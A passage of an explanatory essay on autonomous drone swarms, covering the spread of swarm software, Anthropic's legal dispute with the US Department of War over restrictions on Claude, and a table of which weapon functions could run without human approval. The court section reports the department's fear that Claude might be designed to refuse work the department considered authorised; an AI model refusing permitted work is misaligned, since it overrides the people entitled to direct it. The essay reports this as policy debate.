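**Spread to other groups** is a risk because smaller armies and armed groups may copy good swarm software that major armies develop. Kallenborn says developers can readily share the algorithms once they exist, although a reliable military system still needs serious design and testing. In *Swarming Drones* he adds that swarms require a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to attacks on their information. Crude swarms could therefore spread more easily than good ones, and they would be worse for civilians. A ban wouldn't stop groups that ignore the law, but they would have less software to copy if armies never wrote it.

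How far swarms have developed depends on what counts as one. Kallenborn says Israel first used one in combat in May 2021. Three months earlier, Verbruggen had argued in *Drone swarms* (2021) that such weapons were still some way off, and in 2025 Bates and Quick still found no evidence of a true swarm.

### Where the AI companies stand

AI companies have had to take a position because armies want to use their general-purpose models. Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. A year later Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused the Pentagon's terms, and the two are still in court.

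The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services, in an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026).

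At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused but did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. This position is close to requiring human approval for now while leaving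 autonomous engagement open for later. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he added that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic wanted only to exclude two broad areas of use.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful uses were acceptable. Both sides have a reasonable point. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a model fails, and nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

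The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic's limits were only contractual, because the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

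Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

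Neither court decided how much autonomy weapons should have. No one has publicly reported that Claude steers or aims a ground robot, so the legal outcome may have little direct effect on swarms. If reliability is the only obstacle, better test results could remove it, but testing can't determine whether a government or its supplier should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

### Autonomy by function

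People disagree less about autonomy when they consider one function at a time. Few people in this debate object to a robot steering around rubble by itself, but many object to one deciding to shoot someone. The table applies the arguments about jamming and mistakes to separate functions.

| Function | Can people correct a mistake? | What should happen if the link fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Usually, unless the robot hits someone | The robot drives itself under rules set beforehand |
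| Mapping | Yes, if someone checks the map before relying on it | The robot continues and reports later |
| Labelling people and vehicles | Only until another unit acts on the label | The robot stores the label as unconfirmed |
| Stopping an incoming drone | Not if it hits a friendly aircraft or debris injures someone | The robot may act alone within tight limits |
| Firing at a vehicle | No, if people are in or near it | The robot holds fire, or acts only within limits that a commander has judged safe without new information |
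| Firing at a person | No | The robot holds fire |

Supporters of a ban, of approval and of limits could probably all accept the first two rows and most of the third, but they disagree about the last three. Supporters of commander's choice could use the table as a default, but would want commanders free to depart from it.

Scouting still needs its own rules. Verbruggen includes unarmed swarms in her study because their information can lead to deadly attacks. People therefore need to check the robots' labels before other units act on them, even when the robots drive and map entirely on their own.

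Granting autonomy by function also makes the system harder to build. Verbruggen notes that engineers find a fully autonomous or fully manual system easier to design than one with mixed control. Operators who must suddenly take over need time to understand the situation, and they may make mistakes if they don't get that time. If a scout drives itself for an hour and then needs an operator's decision about a person in a doorway, it should therefore send the recent history along with the picture.

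Separating the functions is also hard to enforce from outside. A robot that already drives, detects and aims by itself may need only a software change to fire without approval, and an inspector looking at the vehicle couldn't see the difference. An army could strengthen the separation with a physical lock on the weapon that only a person's command can release, like the key on Aegis. Other states would still have to trust that the lock existed and nobody had bypassed it.
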